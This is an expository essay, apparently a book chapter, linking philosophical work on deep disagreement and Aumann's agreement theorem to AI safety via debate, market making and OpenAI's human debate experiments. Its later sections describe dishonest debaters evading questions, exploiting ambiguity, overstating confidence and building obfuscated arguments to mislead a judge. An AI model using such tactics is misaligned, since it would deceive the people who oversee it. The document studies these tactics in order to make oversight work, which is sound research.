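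Wittgenstein also imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He wrote that he would give them reasons to change, but that the reasons would run out, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) turned this into a general claim about argument. He starts with two people planning their errands. One wants to buy the fish last so that it stays fresh, and the other wants to buy the ice cream last so that it doesn't melt. They can argue sensibly because they agree about the roads, the shops and the value of fresh fish. Similarly, two baseball fans can settle a dispute about last year's results by checking the record book. Fogelin calls an argument normal if the parties share many such beliefs and preferences, and also share ways of resolving disagreements.

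For Fogelin, a deep disagreement comes from a clash between commitments that normally stay in the background. A dispute is not deep merely because it is heated or drags on because somebody is stubborn. The parties to a deep disagreement may be careful, consistent and unbiased, but Fogelin claims that argument between them becomes impossible because they have no shared background to appeal to.

One of his examples is abortion. Two people may agree about when a fetus's heart begins to beat and about the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about whether the fetus is a person. If one of them believes that an immortal soul enters the egg at conception, that belief is part of a wider religious tradition. Stating it openly does not help, because the two people then face rival systems of belief, each internally coherent.

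Fogelin's other main example is racial quotas. Opponents argue that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Defenders reply that whites as a group wronged blacks as a group, and that the injured group has a claim. Fogelin cannot see how to decide whether groups have moral claims. But he says in a note that everyone sees some force in the argument from individual rights, at least in his experience. If so, the two sides share a starting point for argument, and their disagreement is less deep than he suggests.

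Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, objects that argument can resolve a deep disagreement by showing both parties that they should suspend judgement. Suspending judgement would be a real change of mind, but rational resolution, as the term is used here, requires both parties to accept the same answer. Henderson (2020) points out that Fogelin's argument can also be read as a claim about the common ground that argument needs, which Feldman's objection does not address.

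Other critics think Fogelin exaggerates the need for common ground. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, sees "no cause for alarm", because people can build common ground as they talk. Larry Wright separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from his more radical claim that nothing rational can. For instance, a sceptical patient might reasonably come to accept a treatment after trying it for a month, even if no argument could have persuaded them. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, thinks reason helps to resolve some deep disagreements, and discusses cases drawn mainly from Wittgenstein.

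Barris (2018), in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, replies that the critics overlook that Fogelin's point applies to their own tools. Two people who share no background may also disagree about how to suspend judgement properly, or about which results of a trial matter. Barris goes further than Fogelin, saying that each side's position is literally unintelligible to the other. But if so, it would be hard to tell that they disagreed about anything. Duncan Pritchard, by contrast, thinks people's hinge commitments mostly overlap, so one person can sometimes dislodge another person's hinge commitment indirectly by changing the beliefs around it.

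The dispute between Galileo and Bellarmine fits Pritchard's account better than Barris's. The two men understood each other well and shared a religion, a method of interpretation and most of their astronomy, so if they disagreed deeply, it was on only one point.

### Who has to give a reason first?

Bellarmine also said that "in case of doubt" Christians must keep to the Fathers' reading of scripture. In effect, he treated that reading as the default and required Galileo to produce a demonstration to change it. Michael Williams thinks all justification has this structure, although he would not set the same defaults.

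Cìntora (2011), in *Brief commentary on Michael Williams’ Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism*, quotes Williams's comparison with the law. Some legal systems presume that the accused is guilty until he proves his innocence, which is how the sceptic treats beliefs. Others presume that he is innocent until the accuser proves his guilt, which is how Williams treats them. For Williams, a challenge must mention a specific and relevant way in which the belief might be wrong. *Unterwegs zu einer Erkenntnistheorie nach dem Skeptizismus* (2003) traces this "default and challenge" model to the philosopher Robert Brandom.

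Williams distinguishes whether a person holds a belief responsibly from whether the belief has adequate grounds, for example because it came from a reliable process. The trilemma conflates these two questions. A person who has faced no proper challenge may hold a belief responsibly without being able to show that it has adequate grounds. The sceptic's repeated question is not a proper challenge, so the regress never starts.

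Cìntora replies on the sceptic's behalf that shifting the burden of proof does not justify anyone's belief. Nobody's failure to show that my belief is false gives me evidence that it is true. He therefore regards default entitlements as renamed unsupported assumptions. He adds that a bare request for a reason breaks no rule of rational discussion. Like Machuca, he objects to Williams's reliance on everyday practice because that practice takes for granted the knowledge that the sceptic questions.

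Cìntora supports this with an example from Crispin Wright. You have volunteered for a trial of a drug that inverts colours. Half the volunteers received the drug and half a dummy pill, and you don't know which you took. A wall looks red to you. You have no reason to believe that your colour vision is faulty, but you obviously should not conclude that the wall is red. Cìntora infers that we also need evidence that our eyes work when we have no information about them either way. The example doesn't show this, because the volunteer knows something specific that makes an error quite likely, which is the kind of challenge Williams accepts.

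Cìntora also raises a more serious objection, which is that if a challenge has to be reasonable, a community can protect any belief by calling the challenges to it unreasonable. He imagines creationists who treat revelation as a default and explain away any evidence against it. Williams can reply that these creationists have failed to answer many specific challenges, but they will not accept those challenges as proper ones. Galileo and Bellarmine faced a milder form of this problem. Galileo thought the possibility of a future demonstration was enough to leave the Bible's meaning open, while Bellarmine wanted to see the demonstration. On Williams's model, each could hold his view responsibly, but the model does not determine which default they should use.

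### Choosing a method before knowing the results

The American philosopher Michael Lynch has proposed that people who disagree about principles of evidence should argue about them on practical grounds. In work including his book *In Praise of Reason* (2012), he uses a thought experiment modelled on John Rawls's argument about justice. A group of people are about to move to a planet much like ours, and must decide which ways of forming beliefs its institutions will favour. They do not know which methods are reliable there, or what position and education they will each have.

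Lynch thinks it is sensible to choose methods that most people can use, that anyone can repeat and check in public, and that work for many kinds of question. Observation and experiment meet these criteria much better than a sacred book that only certain people have the authority to interpret, since you might not be one of those people. Nobody making this choice has to assume that observation is reliable, so the argument avoids the circularity that troubled Boghossian's Galileo.

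But Lynch's argument is for adopting a method, and a method can be fair and convenient without leading to the truth. The argument also depends on shared aims. Bellarmine would probably have said that saving souls mattered more than giving everyone an equal chance to check the results, and that he could not pretend not to know that God had written the Bible. The argument works best for people who have to make decisions together and want to be able to explain them to one another. Colin and Ruth, for example, could agree to accept the findings of a surveyor neither had met. If they agreed before he measured the ground, neither could choose a method because of the result it gave.

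### Why honest people should agree, if they start from the same place

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. A person's prior is the set of probabilities he has before seeing any evidence, and his posterior for a claim is its probability once he has taken his evidence into account. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann showed that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two have different evidence and never tell each other what it is.

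To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Colin's posterior is p. Then his posterior is p in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open. The probability of the claim given only their common knowledge is the average of his posteriors across those situations, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, it equals Ruth's posterior, q. They have the same prior, so this probability is the same for both, and p equals q.

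Two people who start with different posteriors can reach this state by talking. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved that if there are finitely many possibilities, people with a common prior who keep announcing their current probabilities will end up with the same probability.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die behind a screen. She tells Colin whether the number is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6, and she tells Ruth whether it is at most 3 or at least 4. Both know that she is doing this. The die shows 1, and each of them works out the probability that it shows either 2 or 3. Colin knows that it shows 1 or 2, so his answer is 1/2. Ruth knows that it shows 1, 2 or 3, so hers is 2/3.

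Colin announces 1/2, from which Ruth learns only that the number is not 5 or 6. She announces 2/3, which implies that it is at most 3. Colin already knew that, so he announces 1/2 again. If he had been told "3 or 4", he would have worked out from Ruth's announcement that the number was 3, and he would now be certain. Ruth therefore realises from his repeated announcement that the number must be 1 or 2, and changes her probability to 1/2.

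People who told each other everything they knew would obviously agree, as *The Communication Cost of Agreement* observes, so the harder question is how little they need to say. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson found that two people with a common prior can very probably agree to within ε by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each knows. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 100 bits to agree to within 0.1 and about 10,000 to agree to within 0.01. He also gave a procedure for people with limited computing power, but conceded that it is far too slow to be practical.

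Agreement takes more effort when it involves more people and more topics. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats aligning AI systems with people as a problem in which many agents must nearly agree about many objectives. Its main result is that once there are enough agents or objectives, reaching agreement takes a lot of effort, however rational the agents are.

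On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on gjm's post *Scott Aaronson* (2015) quotes Aaronson's remark that rational disagreements should follow "unbiased random walks" until they end in agreement. If I can predict that you will bring me closer to your view, I should have moved already, so my next change of mind should be as likely to take me away from your view as towards it. In real arguments, most people instead move towards the other view slowly and predictably, if at all.

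Aumann's proof of the theorem also relies on four unstated assumptions, which Lederman identifies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. One is that the two people have common knowledge of their shared prior, and another is that they have common knowledge that each revises his beliefs by the standard rule. Colin and Ruth could hardly know this much about each other.

For Galileo and Bellarmine, the more important assumption is the common prior. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain it as the condition that people would believe the same thing if they had the same information. Suppose Ruth thinks the die is loaded so that a 1 comes up twice as often as any other number. She and Colin can exchange announcements until both know that it shows 1 or 2. He will still put the probability of a 2 at 1/2 and she will put it at 1/3, even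 though neither has anything left to learn from the other.

To illustrate MacFarlane's suggestion about starting points, suppose the two men start with the following hypothetical probabilities. The phases of Venus then rule out Ptolemy's system and fit the other two equally well.

| | Ptolemy | Tycho | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo before seeing the phases | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Galileo afterwards | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
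| Bellarmine before seeing the phases | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bellarmine afterwards | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Both men have responded correctly to the same observation. Bellarmine now considers Copernicus's theory ten times as probable as he did before, but he is still 90 per cent sure that the Earth stands still. Telling each other their probabilities would change nothing, since neither has any evidence that the other lacks.

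More evidence could bring Galileo and Bellarmine closer to agreement. If astronomers discovered something ten times as probable on Copernicus's system as on Tycho's, Bellarmine's probability for Copernicus would rise from 0.10 to 0.53, and a second independent discovery of the same strength would raise it to 0.92. This kind of disagreement can fade, like the one between the biologists who disagreed only about a distant ancestor. Some trials of debate between AI models use judges with opposed prior beliefs to test whether argument can also bring them closer to agreement.

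But a person's prior also includes how probable they think each discovery would be if a given theory were true, and this determines what they count as evidence for it. If Bellarmine thought a discovery equally probable under both systems, his probability for Copernicus would stay at 0.10, no matter how many such discoveries were made.

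## Two AI models arguing before a human judge: the debate proposal of 2018

Two people who argue before a judge only have to convince the judge, whereas Galileo had to convince a man who applied different rules of evidence. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using this arrangement to train AI. In their game, called debate, two AI models argue about the answer to a question, and a person decides which one has won.

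### Flaws in the flaws

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer. This fails when the question is too hard for the judges. Few people could tell, for example, whether the design of a power station is safe or whether a proof of several thousand pages is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may find it hard to judge what AI systems do once the systems match or exceed human abilities.

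A person who cannot find a mistake may still recognise it when somebody points it out, so developers could train a second model to look for flaws in the first model's answers. But the second model may claim a flaw where there is none, and the person may not be able to tell. Irving, Christiano and Amodei observed that an objection can itself be flawed, and so can the objection to it, without end, just as Ruth could ask Colin for a reason for every reason.

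"AI Safety via Debate" proposed that the models themselves raise objections to each other's answers. In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The person may never have thought about the passport, but can easily check how long the service takes.

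### The rules and when a debate ends

1. Both debaters see the question, and each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
2. The debaters take turns to make short statements, up to a limit fixed in advance.
3. The judge reads the statements and decides which debater told them more that was true and useful.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater for winning.

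A debate ends when a debater resigns or the statements run out, not when the judge feels sure. If the judge's confidence ended the debate, a debater could win with a misleading claim that the opponent needed one more turn to expose. The debaters decide whether to resign, and like strong chess players, they can often tell who will win before the judge can.

The judge's verdict may be wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that verdicts would usually be correct because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

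"AI safety via debate" describes an informal trial with people as debaters, using a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. In the paper's illustration, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

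The pixel ends the argument, as an observation does for a foundationalist. Often nobody has to reveal it, because Bob can expose Alice if she lies about its colour, and if he doesn't challenge her, he admits she is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei reported that lying was extremely difficult in this game, but they left formal experiments for later. Researchers have run trials with human judges since 2023.

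### Working back from the last objection

Suppose Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob can object that the flights cost too much or that the weather will be too cold. If he mentions the cost, Alice can point to a cheap flight, which the judge can look up. If he mentions the cold, she can reply falsely that the judge has a warm coat or truthfully that the judge asked for snow.

To find out who should win, we start at the ends of these exchanges and work backwards. If Bob mentions the cold, Alice wins by choosing the reply about snow. If he mentions the cost, she wins by pointing to the cheap flight. Bob therefore loses whichever objection he chooses, and Alice's recommendation stands. If there were no cheap flight, Bob would win by mentioning the cost, no matter how well Alice could answer the point about the cold.

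The judge sees only one of the possible debates. If a debater can choose among ten statements at each turn, a debate of six statements can go a million ways. But when both debaters play perfectly, the result of the debate the judge sees depends on all the others, because either debater would have made a different statement if it led to a win.

This works because Bob needs to find only one flaw. The rule suits a case that depends on all its parts, but not one built from many weak pieces of evidence. If six independent witnesses name Smith, discrediting one should not clear him. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

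### Dung's theory of attacks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung worked out a general theory of such exchanges in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He ignores the content of the arguments and records only which arguments attack which. He starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and illustrates it with two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A says that B's government is blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise A's government. B replies that A's government doesn't recognise B's either. A then says that B's government is a terrorist government. If they stop there, A wins.

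Dung's cautious reasoner first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. He then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments he has already accepted, and repeats this step until he can add no more. He rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks. The rest are undecided, a third label that also appears in *Introduction to Non(-)monotonic Logic* (2016).

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the reasoner accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. If a fourth argument, D, attacks C, the reasoner accepts D and B and rejects C and A. The reasoner accepts the first argument in such a chain if and only if the number of arguments is odd.

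If the chain never ends, every argument has an attacker. The reasoner then accepts nothing at the first stage, so he has nothing to defend other arguments with at the second, and every argument stays undecided. A bolder reasoner could accept all the odd-numbered arguments or all the even-numbered ones, and either choice would give him an answer to every attack. Endless reasons therefore leave each side with a complete defence, as they did when Colin and Ruth used Post's method.

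Circles cause the same trouble. Dung discusses the arguments that Richard Nixon was a pacifist, since he was a Quaker, and that he was not, since he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so a cautious reasoner accepts neither, while a bolder one could accept either. But if A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, even the bolder reasoner can accept none of the three. To defend A against C, for example, he would have to accept B, which A attacks.

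Dung proved that these problems disappear if there is no endless sequence of attacks. There is then exactly one set of arguments to accept, and it attacks every argument outside it, so nothing stays undecided. A circle counts as an endless sequence because one can go round it for ever. This fits Havlík's suggestion that the trilemma really has only two options. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) describes circles as dialogues in which people keep repeating the same arguments. Having infinitely many arguments is not a problem by itself. If they form separate pairs, and one argument in each pair attacks the other, the reasoner can decide every argument. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) notes that Dung's main results do not require a finite number of arguments, although most later work has assumed one.

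The limit on statements ensures that every debate ends with a winner. But if the debaters could have kept answering each other forever, and the judge believes whoever spoke last, the winner depends only on whether the limit is odd or even. Irving, Christiano and Amodei say the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge's view at the end. They note that asking for the judge's opinion after each statement can test this.

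"AI Safety via Debate" reports only one formal experiment, which showed signs that the debater who goes last has an advantage. The judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits. Two debaters, one required to tell the truth and the other to lie, saw the whole digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels, compared with 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

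In a harder version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. With four pixels, the honest debater won 51 per cent of the time when the liar revealed the last pixel and 68 per cent when the honest debater revealed it. The rules may also have helped some lies, because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater could not show the blank space that would have proved a digit was not an 8.

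### Counting the primes up to 16

The judge does not have to be able to answer the question. Suppose Alice says there are 7 prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are in fact 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob knows this, but the judge has not counted.

Bob divides the range in half and asks Alice how many primes there are in each half. Her two answers must add up to 7, so at least one of them must be wrong. She says there are 4 from 1 to 8, which is correct, and 3 from 9 to 16, which is not. Bob disputes the second answer and halves that range. He continues this way, always disputing a half that Alice has miscounted.

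| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have chosen the half containing it at each stage. If she had said 6, she could have given the true count at every stage, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct claim about a single number.

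Each count that Alice gives is a sub-claim of her original answer. Researchers still use this pattern for claims that are not about numbers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one debater divides a claim into sub-claims, the other can choose one to dispute, and a person judges the last sub-claim.

The chain of reasons stops here at a claim the judge can check without further argument. Hans Albert objected that people break off their reasons at an arbitrary point, but Alice cannot choose a convenient place to stop, because Bob decides which of her sub-claims she must defend. The judge also has to accept that if 15 is not prime, Alice's total is wrong. The Tortoise could refuse that step, so debate needs a judge who makes ordinary inferences.

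Halving also works well for large numbers, since 20 halvings are enough for the primes up to a million. If the last number is too large for the judge to tell whether it is prime, Bob can name two smaller numbers that multiply to give it, and the judge can check the multiplication.

Counting suits this method because the halves simply add up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei doubt that it always works when people combine evidence in less simple ways. The method also has trouble with chance. Suppose Alice claims to have simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and reports heads every time. Bob cannot point to a faulty toss, because any one of them could have come up heads. He can point to the total here, but the researchers do not think cheating always leaves such an obvious sign. Fixing the random numbers in advance would give every toss one correct result, but they think real models probably could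 not learn this version of the game.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out how much debate could achieve in principle. If a single model presents an argument and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions whose right answers have short, checkable proofs. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP. Sudoku is an example, since a puzzle may be hard to solve but a completed grid is easy to check.

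Debate can also settle questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. There may be no short proof, because it would have to cover every possible reply. But if two perfect players play the game once, the judge only has to see who wins. Such problems belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate can settle every problem in this class. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

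The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge can do the final check quickly and without mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which traces the study of such contests to a 1981 paper by Ashok Chandra and others, calls the assumption of unlimited power too strong. Real debaters have limited power, so one may win with an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate.

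A judge can sometimes check a step without knowing what its terms mean, so the proposal assumes less about the judge than it may seem to. In one example, the debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that she is wrong, because her denial conflicts with what she has accepted. She can't reject one of the earlier statements instead, because she has already named this step as the first error in the proof. Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements they do not understand.

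*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read, counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. It proves that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits.

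Their proof uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have used to decide the debate. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If there are m steps and each combines two earlier values, the judge needs log₂(m) bits to read which step Bob means, and three more for its result and the two values that went into it:

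bits needed = log₂(m) + 3

The formula gives 7 bits for 16 steps and about 23 for a million. They add that a judge needs only around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard it is, but that figure leaves out a constant factor. Their lower bound shows that the judge needs at least about 20 bits if every bit of the question matters. If the judge's calculation takes as many steps as the cube of that question's length, the formula gives 63 bits.

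Even 63 bits is very few, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether debates between real language models need so little reading, or how the figure would change for debaters with limited power. A human judge also has to understand what the bits mean. A judge who looks up three values in a million-step calculation must already know how the calculation works.

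### Arguing that the limit is too short

Some questions are too hard to settle within the limit, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. If Bob names an advantage of Bali, she can try to offset it with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to compare with it. To beat her, Bob has to find an advantage that she cannot offset in this way.

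Suppose a debate about a board game allows 100 moves, and Alice says the game will take too long to decide. Bob can respond by trying to win within 100 moves while Alice tries to hold out. If he succeeds, he has shown that the question can be settled within the limit. If perfect play by both sides leaves the game unfinished, the result depends on later moves.

Alice needs to show more than that the game could last a long time. Professional games of Go hardly ever last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves. The possibility of such long games does not prevent a player from forcing an early win.

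Ancient sceptics also argued that people should suspend judgement. Under the rules of debate, a sceptic would have to defend that conclusion against an opponent trying to settle the question. If he won, he would have shown only that the question could not be settled within the debate's length limit, and a longer debate might still settle it.

The judge has to set the right standard for accepting admissions of ignorance. If the standard is too low, debaters will never answer anything, and if it is too high, they will have to guess. Developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance all the time, but they might miss a confident answer to a question that nobody could settle if the opponent could not prove that the question was too hard.

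### Answers that are right from some point on

If we remove the limit, a debater can answer every objection, but the judge never reaches a last statement. The judge could still give a provisional answer after each statement and revise it later. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each published a paper on methods that work this way. Such a method may change its answer any finite number of times, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody knows when that has happened.

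Computer programs are a simple example. Some programs stop and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine in advance, for every program, which will happen. But we can say "It will never stop" and start the program. If it stops, we change our answer to "It stops", and we never have to change it again. Our answer is therefore right from some point on, but while the program is running we can't tell whether we have reached that point.

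To find out how many of 1,000 programs will stop, we can start with the answer 0 and add one whenever a program stops. The answer may change up to 1,000 times. It will eventually be right, but a long period without a change does not prove that it is final.

This uncertainty is worse than the one about the bacterium, where we could stop once the remaining ancestors made little difference. Here the next change could come at any time and might reverse the answer.

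Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, suspects that philosophy is like this. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he compares it to an endless debate in which people keep proposing arguments and counterarguments. In mathematics, a proof can settle a debate, perhaps after a few more rounds to find and repair mistakes. Dai thinks it possible that no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every philosophical problem. He also compares philosophy to a theoretical machine, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit what it has already written. The machine has solved a problem once it has written the right answer and will never edit it again, but an observer cannot tell whether its current answer is the final one.

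Dai's comparison with the machine optimistically assumes that the debate eventually reaches the right answer. More than 2,000 years of argument about the trilemma do not support that assumption, since philosophers could also settle on a wrong answer or never settle. In Dung's theory, an endless chain of attacks leaves the first claim undecided.

One reader suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they continue to agree. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Their agreement would then be weak evidence, because their errors would not be independent. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether people need to understand how philosophy works before they trust AI with crucial questions about the long-term future.

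### Predicting where the arguments will lead

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to avoid fixing the number of statements in a debate. One model predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing the arguments. A second model then shows the person whatever it estimates will move their opinion furthest from that prediction. The first model makes a new prediction, and the two repeat the process until the predictions stop changing. Developers then keep the first model and discard the second.

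Suppose the question is whether Ruth's fence stands on Colin's land, and the first model predicts that the person will put the probability at 0.5. The second model produces the plan of the gardens, which raises the person's probability to 0.8. It then produces evidence that the surveyor was careless, which lowers it to 0.6. If nothing else would change the person's mind, the first model, if well trained, predicts 0.6 from the start, because its prediction already accounts for both pieces of evidence.

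The name comes from markets in which people bet on an event. If traders could profit by changing how likely the event is, and the price does not move, the price must already reflect whatever they could do. Here the event is the person's final opinion, which the traders influence with arguments. Hubinger thinks this could improve on debate because it would take account of every argument that might convince the person, not only the best arguments for two positions.

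The second model must try to change the person's opinion as much as possible at each step, without planning ahead. If it planned ahead, it could reveal a good argument in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each.

A stable opinion can still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince a person more than true ones, though he hopes that letting the models question each other would help. At best, the first model predicts what a person would believe after hearing everything, which isn't enough to resolve a dispute rationally. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which proposes market making for groups of language models, says its method replaces a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives. But in Hubinger's version, the second model succeeds by changing the person's mind, so persuasion still matters.

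The first comment on Hubinger's post raises a different problem. If a person reads a hundred arguments, the first model can at best predict what that person will think after reading them. A debate of a hundred statements may do better, because its result can depend on an enormous number of possible exchanges that nobody has to read.

The person's opinion may also never settle. For example, someone who always sides with the last speaker might keep moving between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the first model has no information about which side will speak last, its best prediction may be a steady 0.5, the same as for someone who finds the evidence evenly balanced. Hubinger's detailed procedure also allows training to stop after a chosen number of rounds, in which case the prediction may depend on who spoke last.

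## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find: OpenAI's debate experiments and later protocols

Bob could beat Alice at counting primes because he knew how many there were in each half of the range. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI models and found that an honest debater often lacks such knowledge. He may be sure his opponent's answer is wrong but unable to say which part of her argument is wrong.

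### Physics puzzles for people who don't know physics

*Writeup* explains why Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used human experts. Paying a physicist according to how good his answers look to a layperson encourages him to be lazy and wrong. Rules that make such an expert honest might also work for AI models that know more than their judges.

Two debaters who understood a question argued in front of a judge who didn't. One was honest throughout and defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers and their contractors played the debaters. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

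The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the melted ice fills that space. The team dropped a question about slinkies because none of the debaters could explain what videos showed happening.

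The first judges were workers recruited online, who tended to rush. The team then tried clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but these debates didn't work reliably either. For later experiments, the researchers went back to online workers and screened them. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer.

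### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the dishonest one could usually avoid the weak parts of his case. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater asked what she meant by uneven density, then asked a question of his own. Judges lost track of which points he had answered.

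The researchers changed the rules each time they found a new trick.

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and changed the subject | The debaters make short claims and objections, and one disputed objection becomes the only topic of the next round |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | The opponent can make the step from the claims to the answer the next topic |
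| Changed the meaning of his words | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of him |
| Raised the same question again and again | A debater pays part of his score to choose the next topic |
| Claimed to be more certain than he was | Debaters state probabilities, and their scores depend on how accurate these are |

The last rule is needed because a debater can win often by exaggerating. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to whoever gave the truth the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The last rule instead scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability he gave to the truth. With base-2 logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.03 points on his opponent each time the claim is true and loses 7.6 each time it is false. Over 100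 such claims, he gains 2.8 points and loses 15.3.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone increases without making the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill over, but none occurs. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step his opponent attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

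In cross-examination, the honest debater questions copies of her opponent saved at the moment he made the statement. The copies have no information about which step she will attack, so they cannot choose a meaning that avoids her attack. If they consistently answer "the ice alone", she attacks the step that concludes the water will spill over. If they give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction.

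Developers can copy an AI model but not a person, so the human debaters needed a substitute for copying. In one method, they returned to the earlier point in the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, and continued from there. In another, they brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

In theory, cross-examination extends the range of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs may be far too long for anyone to read. Both this result and the original assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

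### One false step among a thousand

Elizabeth Barnes ran into the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was sure that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The rules let an argument stand unless the opponent could point to a flaw in it.

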